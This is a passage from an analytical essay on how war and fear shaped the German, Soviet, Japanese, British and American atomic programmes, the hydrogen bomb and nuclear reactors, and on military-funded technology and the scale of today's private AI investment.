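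By early 1940 the group's leading theorist, Werner Heisenberg, had told the army that a reactor might run on natural uranium and that nearly pure uranium-235 would be a powerful explosive. That summer his colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker worked out that a reactor would produce plutonium, which would also be explosive. American physicists had reached the same conclusion only about two months earlier.

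But the Nazis had driven many Jewish scientists out of Germany, and the army soon lost another leading physicist, Peter Debye, the Dutch director of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin. When the army took over the institute, it told him to become a German citizen or step aside, and he left for the United States. Germany was also short of cyclotrons, the particle accelerators that physicists needed to make the first traces of plutonium. Popp and colleagues count 14 working cyclotrons in the world in 1939, including nine in America and none in Germany.

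German physicists also never repeated the calculation that Frisch and Peierls made in Britain in 1940. A bomb has to use fast neutrons, which come straight from fission. If something slows them down, the uranium blows itself apart before much of it has reacted. Popp and colleagues found no German work on fast neutrons in uranium-235. Peierls, as quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), thought this was why the Germans overestimated how big a bomb would be and how hard it would be to build.

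### Graphite and heavy water

The material that slows the neutrons in a natural-uranium reactor must not absorb many of them. The practical choices were graphite and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Germany chose heavy water. For decades the usual explanation was that the physicist Walther Bothe made a mistake when testing graphite in January 1941. Heisenberg said so in a 1967 interview, and Ord repeats a version of the story.

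Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. Their figures show how readily each material absorbs neutrons, in units called millibarns, so lower is better:

| Material | Wartime figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| German graphite (Siemens) | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Standard American graphite | 6.7 | 5.5 |
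| Graphite developed for the first American reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 |

Bothe's figure was about a fifth too high because he used the same wrong value as Fermi for how carbon scatters neutrons. A member of the Uranium Club had calculated that no reactor could work with a figure above 7.8, so even after correction the German graphite was barely usable. The problem was a tiny amount of boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Bothe was right that German graphite was unsuitable, although he did not know why.

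The war probably made this problem worse. Siemens had made its best graphite from American petroleum coke, but those imports stopped in January 1940, and the company increasingly had to use coke made from coal. In the United States, the war had the opposite effect. After physicists found an exceptionally pure coke in Pennsylvania, they offered the largest graphite manufacturer the highest priority rating, and within a week the War Production Board had commandeered the manufacturer's capacity.

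Heavy water came from a plant in occupied Norway, which produced it as a by-product of making hydrogen for fertiliser. The historian Mark Walker thinks Germany chose heavy water because it looked cheap and available, and in *Nazis and the Bomb* he too rejects the story of Bothe's mistake. Popp and colleagues date the army's choice of heavy water to May 1940, eight months before Bothe's test, while Park and colleagues think the army ruled out graphite only in February 1942. If the earlier date is right, the test cannot have caused the decision.

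The plant produced only about 10 kilograms of heavy water a month at first. German scientists found ways to make much more, but Norwegian saboteurs and Allied bombers eventually stopped production. Germany's last reactor experiment, in the spring of 1945, used about 1,400 kilograms and came close to a self-sustaining chain reaction. The first American heavy-water reactor had used about 6,300 kilograms a year earlier.

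### The decision of 1942

Until late 1941 German leaders expected to win quickly and saw little need for new weapons. In December the Red Army counter-attacked outside Moscow and the United States entered the war. Army Ordnance now wanted to support uranium research only if it would produce something useful in the foreseeable future. Its scientists replied that a bomb was possible in principle, but would take enormous resources and could not be ready soon. In early 1942 the army handed the project to a civilian research council, which kept it at laboratory scale. By June the munitions minister, Albert Speer, had also concluded that a bomb was not worth attempting, though he supported work on a small reactor.

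Popp and colleagues estimate that Germany spent about 10 million marks on nuclear research during the war. They also calculate that a mark was about as heavy a burden on the German economy as a dollar was on the American one. By that measure, Germany spent less in the entire war than the $15 million the United States spent before it committed fully in September 1942.

Germany could have spent more on its bomb programme. The V-2 rocket cost about 2 billion marks and used some 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced labourers, a third of whom died. Enriching uranium on the American scale would still have been extremely hard. Finding the builders and protecting such huge plants from bombers would probably have been harder than supplying the electricity, which Popp and colleagues emphasise. By the end of the war Oak Ridge was using nearly 1 per cent of American electricity, which would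 have been about 3 per cent of Germany's output in 1943.

A few plutonium bombs would have been more realistic, but only if Germany had started early. Popp and colleagues assume that Germany needed several bombs by the end of 1944 to change the course of the war. They conclude that it would have had to begin a large programme by about mid-1940, and they think success was very unlikely even then. But in mid-1940 Germany had just defeated France and saw no need for such a weapon, and by the time the war had turned against it, it had too little time left to build one.

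The army's judgement was therefore sound. Even the United States did not test a bomb until ten weeks after Germany had surrendered.

### Did the German scientists want a bomb?

In the summer of 1945 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and recorded their conversations with hidden microphones. Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* describes their reactions to the news of Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first refused to believe it. Weizsäcker soon suggested that they had failed to build a bomb because the physicists had, on principle, not wanted to succeed. Otto Hahn, who had helped discover fission, said he did not believe that. Erich Bagge, another member of the group, privately called it "absurd" to say this of all of them.

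Heisenberg said he had been glad at heart to be working on a reactor rather than a bomb. He also said that in 1942 the scientists would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 workers. Both could be true, since someone unsure about wanting a weapon is unlikely to stake his reputation on asking for a huge budget to build it.

The journalist Robert Jungk's 1956 bestseller presented Heisenberg's reluctance as a secret plan to keep the bomb from Hitler. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, reports that Heisenberg told Jungk in a letter that he did not want to be seen as having resisted Hitler. Jungk printed the letter's praise in the Danish edition and left out the criticism. In Gottstein's account, Heisenberg found that a bomb would take too long and was relieved that this spared him a moral decision, but he neither sabotaged the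 work nor failed at it. Gottstein knew Heisenberg well but is hardly neutral, having worked at his institute for twenty years after the war.

Walker describes the scientists as "neither heroes nor villains". He thinks they did not hold back their research to deny Hitler a bomb, but they also did not push as hard as they could have. He makes an exception for a small group under the army physicist Kurt Diebner, which tested a nuclear device in the last months of the war, though it is unclear whether the test set off any nuclear reactions.

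In his more recent book, Walker writes that whether the scientists tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means. He thinks they did, if it means working as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues disagree sharply, pointing out that the army's review in early 1942 drew on 140 secret reports but described no practical work on plutonium and nothing on how a bomb would work. This is strong evidence that the scientists did not try very hard, but it does not show their motives, because a physicist who thought a bomb was years away had little reason to work out the details.

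### The race that Germany had left

On 22 June 1942, the same month that Speer gave up on a bomb, Arthur Compton, the head of atomic research in Chicago, wrote to Vannevar Bush in alarm. If the Germans knew what the Americans knew, he warned, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, notes that Compton had no intelligence about German work. He assumed that German scientists were as capable as American ones. The warning also suited him, because he wanted the American programme to move faster.

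American fear of a German bomb peaked around this time and helped push the project from research into production. The fear was reasonable because the two countries had made similar progress until early 1942. But Germany was reducing its effort just as the American project expanded.

Some evidence of this was in print. Popp and colleagues count about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in German journals during the war, many by the scientists a bomb project would have needed. In August 1942 Peierls and his assistant Klaus Fuchs surveyed recent German papers for the British and found little to alarm them. Soviet scientists drew a similar conclusion from a book on cosmic rays that Heisenberg published during the war. Nobody could be sure, though, because a government with a secret project might keep publishing harmless papers to hide it.

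By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had an informant at a German scientific publisher, had decided that the German project was making no real progress. Groves did not accept this, and wrote in January 1944 that he could not disregard the possibility of a German bomb while reports of German uranium stocks remained unexplained. This position was cautious but almost impossible to disprove without capturing the laboratories.

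Other American leaders were less worried by then. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing the race in the past tense, five months before the Allied intelligence mission in Europe reached its conclusion.

Germany did not build an atomic bomb, but Walker argues that without the German project, and credible reports about it, the United States would not have had one in the summer of 1945.

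### Britain

Britain had the best theory in 1941, but its factories were already busy with aircraft, ships and munitions, and German bombers could reach any plant it built. The MAUD report's low cost estimate made a British plant look possible for a while, but the work needed far more than Britain could spare. Construction of each of the two largest American enrichment plants employed about 20,000 workers at its peak.

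In August 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to combine their countries' bomb programmes. British scientists joined Los Alamos, while others worked on reactors in Canada, at Montreal and later at Chalk River. This sped up work on the bomb but left Britain without nuclear plants of its own. Congress cut off most of the cooperation in 1946, and early the next year British ministers decided to build their own bomb.

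### Japan

Japan's programme grew to about 100 researchers in 1941. The country had two working cyclotrons in 1939, so in that respect it was better equipped than Germany. But Ord lists Japan and the Soviet Union as countries that struggled to get enough uranium. In April 1945 an American air raid destroyed the Tokyo building where physicists were trying to enrich uranium. The project was still far from producing a bomb, so the raid did not decide the outcome.

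### The Soviet Union

Soviet physicists had made a strong start. Ord, citing the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), says they worked out independently that a bomb would need fast neutrons. In August 1940 Igor Kurchatov and three colleagues sent the Academy of Sciences a plan for a chain reaction. One of them calculated that a reactor would need 2.5 tons of uranium oxide and 15 tons of heavy water. The country had no uranium mines, so, according to *An Early History of Heavy Water*, Kurchatov sent assistants to buy uranium nitrate from photographic shops in Leningrad.

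Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 pushed Soviet fission research far down the list of priorities. Georgy Flerov, one of the physicists, was serving in the air force near Voronezh when he looked through journals in the local university library and noticed that Western fission scientists had stopped publishing. This was a clue that the Americans were secretly building a bomb.

The Soviet programme resumed in 1943 under Kurchatov, with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. It was not very secret. When one physicist got lost on his way to the Moscow laboratory, a child told him it was over the fence, "where they're making the atomic bomb".

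### What the spies provided

Soviet intelligence gave Kurchatov much more than his small staff could have produced alone. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a minister's private secretary in London, passed on a summary of the MAUD report, at about the time American scientists were learning of it. In March 1943 spies told the Soviets that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium for a bomb. An unidentified physicist codenamed Perseus supplied 237 summaries of secret American papers that spring.

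The most valuable source was Fuchs, the physicist who had helped Peierls assess German research. According to *Bruno Touschek in Glasgow* (2020), Fuchs joined the British project in May 1941 and began passing information to the Soviets. He went to Los Alamos in 1944, and by October 1945 he had given the Soviets a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who also worked at Los Alamos, gave them more information on its design.

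Most of the spies acted out of conviction. Many were communists, and the Soviet Union was an ally when they began spying. Soviet officers rarely offered physicists money and had more success appealing to the good of the world.

Soviet spying in Canada was less productive. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected and exposed a spy ring that included the British physicist Alan Nunn May, who had passed on uranium samples. But *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021) finds that the spies in Canada revealed nothing directly useful for designing weapons.

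The US government also disclosed a good deal openly. Three days after the attack on Nagasaki, it published a long account of the project, partly to make clear what scientists could and could not discuss. The first edition contained a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which a fission product absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials removed the sentence from the second edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two realised that the problem was important.

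Ord reports that people often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years. That seems plausible, but Kurchatov had too little uranium and too few people to use much of the information during the war. He said that uranium captured in Germany brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year, so the uranium may have helped almost as much as the spying.

### From Hiroshima to August 1949

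According to *The atomic bomb* (2026), Stalin ordered a rapid expansion of the Soviet project after the Potsdam Conference, which ended four days before the attack on Hiroshima. The attack removed the biggest uncertainty by proving that a bomb would work. *Sobolev of the Euler School* (2008) quotes an August 1945 report in which Kurchatov's laboratory said it had enough data to design plants for three of the four methods known abroad.

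The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a plutonium device that closely followed the American design, on 29 August 1949. Most of the work took place in peacetime, in a country still recovering from invasion, and fear of the United States made it urgent. The fighting had mostly delayed the Soviet programme, although it had also given Moscow access to German uranium and an alliance that made spying easier.

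### The five programmes compared

| Country | Threat | Industry | Scientists | Knowledge | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Feared a German bomb, but was safe from bombers | Large, with capacity to spare | 6,000 to 10,000, including refugees | Learned about fast neutrons from Britain | Full from late 1942 |
| Germany | Expected a quick victory until late 1941 | Large, but short of materials and exposed to bombing | Strong, but weakened by expulsions | Knew of plutonium, but had no bomb theory | Small throughout |
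| Britain | Under air attack from 1940 | Fully occupied with the war | Strong, including refugees | Best theory in 1941 | Moderate, then joined the American project |
| Soviet Union | Invaded in 1941 | Fighting for survival, and short of uranium | About 20 on the project in 1943 | Good theory, with much help from spies | Small until August 1945, then full |
| Japan | At war with the United States from late 1941 | Short of uranium and later bombed | About 100 | Early research only | Moderate from 1941 |

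The United States was the safest of the five countries at home and made the most progress, while the Soviet Union, which faced the gravest threat in 1941, responded by cutting its programme. The war gave every government a reason to want a bomb, but it also gave most of them more urgent uses for their steel, workers and physicists.

The war also made governments impatient. Bush, much like German Army Ordnance, wanted only weapons that would be ready in time for this war. American leaders had more reason to be hopeful because they had spare industry that no enemy could bomb. Five cases are too few to show which of these advantages mattered most.

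The scientists' estimates also made a difference. Britain's MAUD Committee was over-optimistic in its report, and that optimism helped to start the only programme that finished a bomb during the war. A few months after the report, German scientists told their government, more accurately, that a bomb would be expensive and slow to build.

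## Cold War hydrogen bombs, submarine reactors and power stations

The five bomb programmes all ran during a world war, so we cannot use them to separate the effect of fighting from the effect of fear. The Cold War is a better test of fear, because the United States and the Soviet Union spent four decades preparing for a war with each other that never came. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American scientists and politicians wanted to respond by building the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon.

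### The dispute over the "Super"

A hydrogen bomb uses fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy, as well as fission. The plan in 1949 for this bomb, then known as the "Super", was to use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen found in heavy water. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more of it makes a bigger explosion, so the only limit on the bomb's power was what an aircraft or ship could carry.

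The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over from the Manhattan Project, asked its scientific advisers whether to make an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), which Oppenheimer chaired, gave such an effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. All eight members present still opposed it. Six, including Conant, thought the United States should never build a weapon whose main use would be to kill civilians. They argued that if the Soviet Union built one, American atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to make American restraint conditional on a Soviet pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test that broke the pledge.

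In the same report, these advisers asked the AEC to study new plants for producing fissile material and to work harder on battlefield atomic weapons, so they were not against arming.

The AEC's five commissioners also disagreed, as their chairman, David Lilienthal, explained to President Truman in a memorandum (Lilienthal 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). Lilienthal and two others opposed building the Super at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and to build the Super if that failed. All five accepted that the work would take at least three years and that the Soviets could probably do it about as quickly. They also agreed that by 1956 the Super might add little to the damage the United States could do with ordinary atomic bombs.

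They disagreed mainly about what restraint would achieve. Dean thought that publicly renouncing the Super would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and have no good effect on the Kremlin. Another commissioner, Henry Smyth, answered that a decision not to build was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff sided with Dean, and Senator Brien McMahon pressed for a crash programme. Truman complained of "being blitzed into the thing by the military establishment", according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, though he seems to have had little doubt about the outcome. On 31 January 1950, his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* announced that work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

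The design the advisers had examined did not work. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better one, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate supply of fusion fuel. The United States tested it on 1 November 1952, 33 months after Truman's announcement. The Manhattan Project had taken 34 months from Groves's appointment to its first test. The similar times suggest that a crash programme does not need a world war, although the two tasks were not equally hard, because the hydrogen bomb's designers started with working laboratories and reactors.

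Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a weapons laboratory, later concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that Oppenheimer's committee had been basically right. Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948, so American restraint might not have stopped them. But they did not test a bomb of comparable design until November 1955, which suggests the United States had more time than Truman's military advisers feared.

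### The Korean War and the bomb plants

Hydrogen bombs were expected to need tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that reactors make. The reactors at Hanford could produce it only by making less plutonium, so in May 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission decided to build two new ones, according to a history in the online archive of ICAAD, a human rights group. The commission later chose Savannah River, in South Carolina, as the site.

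North Korea invaded the South on 25 June, and in August Truman ordered a study of how to make more fissile material. As a result, the AEC added three more reactors at Savannah River and a uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky. According to ICAAD's documents, this expansion cost $1.4 billion, about what the Manhattan Project had spent on plants, without adjusting for inflation. Truman approved a second expansion in 1952. In a letter, he put its cost at about $4.2 billion, down from a first estimate of $5.4 billion (Truman Library, 1952). By early 1957, Time reported, the AEC's investment in plant had grown from $1.2 billion to almost $7 billion in ten years.

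Fear of the Soviet Union was enough to start the hydrogen bomb program, but most of the money for production plants came after fighting broke out in Korea. The plants took years to build and could do little for the soldiers there, so the Korean War probably increased funding mainly by making a larger war seem more likely.

The AEC and its advisers said they could see no peaceful use for the hydrogen bomb. But the heat from a reactor could drive a turbine in a ship or a power station.

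### Rickover and light water

A diesel submarine has to come up for air to run its engines, and underwater it relies on batteries that soon run down. A reactor needs no air, so it could keep a submarine underwater for weeks. Captain Hyman Rickover, an engineer who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, had to find a reactor small and reliable enough for a submarine.

A light-water reactor uses ordinary water, rather than heavy water, to carry away heat and slow the neutrons. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons for the reactor to run on natural uranium, but the navy could get enriched uranium from plants built for the bomb. Using ordinary water gave the navy a compact reactor with a coolant that engineers already knew how to pump. Rickover chose a pressurised-water design, in which high pressure keeps the water from boiling as it passes through the reactor. This hot water then boils a separate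 supply of water to make steam for the turbine.

The first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, went to sea in January 1955. Rickover had also backed a reactor cooled by liquid sodium for a second submarine, the Seawolf. The reactor's steam system leaked, and the navy replaced the reactor with a light-water one.

President Eisenhower promised in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953 to share the benefits of nuclear energy. The government wanted a civilian power station quickly, so Rickover's team adapted a reactor design from a cancelled aircraft carrier project. The station, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began supplying electricity in December 1957, but its electricity cost far more than electricity from coal. Officials had picked a light-water reactor because the design was ready, although nobody had shown that it was the best way to generate electricity.

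### Cowan's lock-in argument

The economist Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) uses this history as an example of lock-in. His argument starts from increasing returns, where a technology improves as people use it. Builders learn to make it more cheaply, and buyers become surer of what they will get. A technology with a head start can therefore beat a rival that would have been better with equal experience.

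Suppose, for example, that the first light-water plant costs 100, the first plant of a rival design costs 90, and the cost of either design falls by 10 per cent each time the number built doubles. With equal experience, the rival is always a tenth cheaper. But if the navy has already paid for seven light-water reactors, the eighth costs about 73, and the rival design would not be cheaper than that until its fifth plant. A power company that wants one plant will therefore buy a light-water plant, and its order makes the next one cheaper. To make the rival competitive, somebody would have to pay extra for its first few plants, and most of the benefit would go to later buyers.

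In Cowan's account, the navy gave light-water reactors a head start, and by the time other designs were ready, they were too far behind to catch up. According to Ruttan, seven prototype power plants with different coolants and neutron-slowing materials were still running in the United States in 1962. By the mid-1960s the experiments were over, and the standard designs were Westinghouse's pressurised-water reactor and a General Electric version that let the water boil inside the reactor. The two companies had sold their early plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, but the sales gave them experience and made buyers more confident. Power companies did little nuclear research of their own and, Ruttan says, assumed that a reactor was just another way to boil water.

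Nuclear power also received government help from outside the navy. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) reports that AEC research made up about a fifth of all federal research spending just after the war, and that power reactors took around 40 per cent of it on average. The government also limited what companies would have to pay after an accident. The value of that subsidy is very uncertain, but the study estimates that by 2005 it was worth at least as much as the AEC's whole research budget for civilian power reactors between 1954 and 1972.

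### Was light water the worse design?

Cowan wrote that light water was considered inferior to other technologies. Each of its main rivals had some real advantages:

| Design | Attractions | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Light water | Compact, with long naval experience | Needs enriched uranium, and usually has to shut down to refuel |
| Heavy water (Canada) | Runs on natural uranium and can refuel while running | Heavy water is expensive |
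| Gas-cooled graphite (Britain, and France at first) | Hot gas can generate electricity more efficiently, and graphite heats up slowly if cooling fails | Large and expensive to build |
| Sodium-cooled breeder | Can make more fissile material than it uses | Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water |

It is much harder to say whether any of them would have beaten light water. Britain kept developing gas-cooled reactors, but its second generation was years late and far over budget, and in the 1980s Britain chose a pressurised-water reactor for its next station. A high-temperature gas-cooled plant at Fort St Vrain, Colorado, was shut down for much of its short operating life. France gave up its own gas-cooled design in 1969 and then built dozens of light-water reactors quickly.

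Cowan's defenders can reply that the other designs did badly because engineers had less practice with them. That may be true, but one could say the same of any failed technology. Canada's heavy-water reactors are better evidence for his view, because they worked well despite much less investment.

What counts as "inferior" also depends on who is judging. A power company cares about cost, its neighbours care about accidents, and a diplomat might care most about weapons. Reactors that run on natural uranium make it easier for a country to obtain plutonium for a bomb, because it doesn't have to enrich the fuel.

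There is therefore strong evidence for a naval head start, but much weaker evidence that a better reactor lost because of it. Ruttan argues that safety, health and environmental concerns had stopped the growth of American nuclear power by the end of the 1970s. Many of these concerns would have applied to any reactor.

### Ruttan's six technologies

Nuclear power is one of six general-purpose technologies that Ruttan credits largely to military research and procurement. The others are aircraft, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space technology. He argues that each would have been "substantially delayed" without military money, mainly because military orders let producers gain experience and lower their costs before civilians would buy the new products.

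Military spending helped develop civilian technologies such as the Boeing 707 airliner. In the late 1940s Boeing doubted that early sales of a passenger jet would cover the cost of developing it. An air force contract for a jet tanker to refuel bombers in flight solved that problem. IBM entered the computer market because of the Korean War, with a machine it first called the Defense Calculator. The army had paid for ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, whose first program simulated the ignition of a hydrogen bomb, so the bomb did contribute something to civilian technology, though only indirectly.

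Ruttan's figures are most useful for semiconductors. Researchers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, made the first working transistor in December 1947 while looking for better communications equipment. By 1953 the Army Signal Corps was paying for about half of Bell's transistor development. It also paid for a large transistor factory in Pennsylvania and subsidised plants at General Electric, RCA and other companies. As late as 1960, military and related buyers accounted for almost 80 per cent of semiconductor sales. The armed forces also wanted a second supplier for their purchases, which helped new firms enter the business.

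To estimate the possible delay roughly, suppose military buyers had taken 80 per cent of all the semiconductors made up to some date. Without them, the industry would have had a fifth of the experience, leaving it 2.3 doublings of cumulative output behind. If each doubling cut costs by 20 per cent, semiconductors would have cost about two thirds more. If civilian sales doubled every two years, the industry would have caught up between four and five years later. The real delay could have been longer, because high prices would have deterred civilian buyers, or shorter, because engineers working on missile parts might have worked on telephones or radios instead.

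A delay of that size would fit Ruttan's phrase. In his book, as quoted by Brauer, he makes the more extreme claim that nuclear power "would not have been developed at all" without military procurement. This is hard to accept, given physicists' interest in nuclear power before the war.

### What Higgs objected to

In a 2006 review, *Higgs on Government Programs and Economic Growth*, the economic historian Robert Higgs called the title of Ruttan's book foolish because growth depends on peace. He thought Ruttan had studied government subsidies and purchases that happened to carry a military label, not war itself. The label mattered politically because the US government had been willing to spend more on defence research than on any other kind.

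Higgs also objected that Ruttan seemed to have picked technologies in which he already knew the government had played a large part. A list of successes cannot show how often military research leads to anything useful. Brauer cites the Strategic Defense Initiative, the 1980s missile defence programme, as an expensive project that had produced no general-purpose technology.

Higgs's main complaint was about opportunity cost, or what the same money and engineers could have produced elsewhere. Faster progress in computers benefits the public only if it is worth more than what people gave up for it. Ruttan never calculated the overall return, and Higgs doubted that anyone could, because nobody buys and sells national defence in a market. Ruttan admitted that the opportunity costs had been very heavy.

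His evidence partly answers this criticism. Boeing's doubts about a passenger jet and the Signal Corps' share of Bell's budget show that military money reached projects that private investors were slow to fund. Some products therefore probably arrived earlier, but this evidence cannot show that they were worth the price.

Brauer only partly succeeds in showing that civilian routes were available. The first American satellite went up in January 1958 on a rocket derived from an army missile. Another followed about six weeks later on the Vanguard rocket, whose design came from weather research. But the Naval Research Laboratory ran Vanguard, so even this alternative depended partly on the armed forces.

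Higgs was more confident about markets than his evidence justified. He expected inventors in free markets never to run out of promising ideas, but even if he was right, they might not have paid for computer networks in the 1960s. Ruttan forecast the opposite about private firms, with little more evidence.

### The return on defence research

More recent studies replace some of these judgements with estimates. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) examines whether government research money crowds out private research. It uses data on individual French firms and on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

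Governments may favour industries that are already growing, so Moretti and his co-authors predicted each industry's defence funding from changes in the country's total defence research, which mostly reflect politics and security. They found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led companies to spend roughly 5 per cent more of their own money on research, and productivity rose too. This is good evidence against the claim that public funding completely displaces private research spending within an industry, but it does not provide the comparison Higgs wanted between defence and civilian research.

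Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, come closer to doing that. They went through the major changes Congress had made to five federal agencies' research budgets since the Second World War and looked for those that had little to do with the state of the economy. They then followed productivity for up to 15 years after each one.

They estimate that nondefence research returned 140 to 210 per cent, and credit it with at least a fifth of the growth in business productivity since the war. They find little sign of a lasting gain from defence research. They suggest that secrecy kept some military results from spreading, and that more of the money went on developing particular products and less on basic research.

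Defence research may still have been useful despite this result. The estimates for defence are very imprecise, and 15 years may be too short. In the late 1960s the Defense Department began building the network that became the internet, but the public did not use it widely until about 25 years later. A study with a 15-year limit would miss most of that benefit.

Their division between defence and nondefence research also differs from that between war and peace. Most of the extra nondefence money in their data went to NASA, the civilian space agency that the United States created after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. The United States may therefore have funded some of the research with the highest returns out of fear of the Soviet Union, even though a civilian agency ran it and much of the work was public.

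## Who pays for AI, and what wars have added to it

Artificial intelligence is not one of Ruttan's six technologies, although the American military paid for some of its earliest research. The Office of Naval Research funded the perceptron, a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated in 1958. Ruttan mentions that the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, had supported AI since the early 1960s. He admits that in the mid-1970s he would have seen little commercial importance in that work. Private companies now pay for most AI research.

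### What companies spend

AI companies need data centres, which are large buildings full of specialised chips, both to train their models and to run them for customers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds up what five American companies told investors they would spend in 2026 on buildings, chips and other equipment:

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
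|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| SpaceX, including xAI | up to $88 billion |
| Total | up to $828 billion |

For comparison, the United States is spending roughly $1 trillion on defence this fiscal year.

The companies have already spent most of this money. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) finds that the first four spent over $515 billion in the first nine months of the year. They spent more than $210 billion of that in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They need to spend about as much in the fourth quarter as in the third to reach their combined target of $720–740 billion.

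Commitments are promises to pay later, so they can look much bigger than current spending. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to disclose its commitments because it plans to sell shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company's amended filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. Only $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and about half of the total falls due by the end of 2030. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that Anthropic expects to pay $150–175 billion for computing that was not included in the total at that time.

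Even the first year's payments are large for a company of Anthropic's size. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion annualized, and it had an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

Adding these commitments to the $828 billion would count some spending twice. If a cloud company builds a data centre and rents it to Anthropic, the data centre appears in both the cloud company's capital spending and Anthropic's commitments.

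### AI and the Manhattan Project as shares of GDP

At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 per cent of American GDP. The same share of today's economy would be about $122 billion a year, according to *How big could an AI Manhattan project get?* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that an AI campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion, so $122 billion would buy about three.

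AI's share of GDP is harder to work out, because the big companies also build abroad and buy equipment for other purposes. The estimates vary widely depending on what they count:

| What is counted | Share of US GDP | Compared with the Manhattan Project's peak |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centres, chips and networks in the United States, early 2026 | 0.8% | 2 times |
| All American computing infrastructure, early 2026 | 1.5% | nearly 4 times |
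| The five companies' planned spending worldwide, 2026 | 2.7% | nearly 7 times |
| Projected American AI construction, average for 2025–2032 | 3.6% | 9 times |

The first two figures come from Juniewicz (2026), *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*. The third is the $828 billion divided by the GDP that Epoch AI's conversion implies. In its own estimates, Epoch AI assumes that about 70 per cent of such spending takes place in the United States, which would reduce the third figure to 1.9 per cent. The last figure is Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast. If he is right, the AI boom will be larger relative to the economy than the American canal, railway, electricity, motorway or telecoms booms were.

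The 0.8 per cent figure is the best guide to what companies have invested in AI in the United States, though it is out of date because spending has risen so much since the spring. Even on that cautious figure, private companies are putting twice as large a share of the economy into AI as the government put into the atomic bomb.

The Manhattan Project had one purpose, whereas many of these data centres run models for paying customers and use only part of their capacity to develop better ones. In both cases, though, research cost much less than construction.

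Military budgets for AI are small by comparison. The Pentagon's budget request for the 2026 fiscal year included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, most of it for drones, which is less than 2 per cent of what the five companies plan to spend. Other parts of the budget pay for AI too, and some of those are secret. But even if the total were several times higher, the armed forces would provide only a small share of the money for AI.

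### Crowding out without a war

Private investment on this scale can crowd out other investment, much as government borrowing may have done in Britain during the wars with France. The economist Dean Baker thinks this is already happening. His *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) notes that businesses in several parts of the United States cannot find construction workers, partly because the government has deported many of them. Investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Computer prices, which used to fall, rose at a yearly rate of 13.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026.

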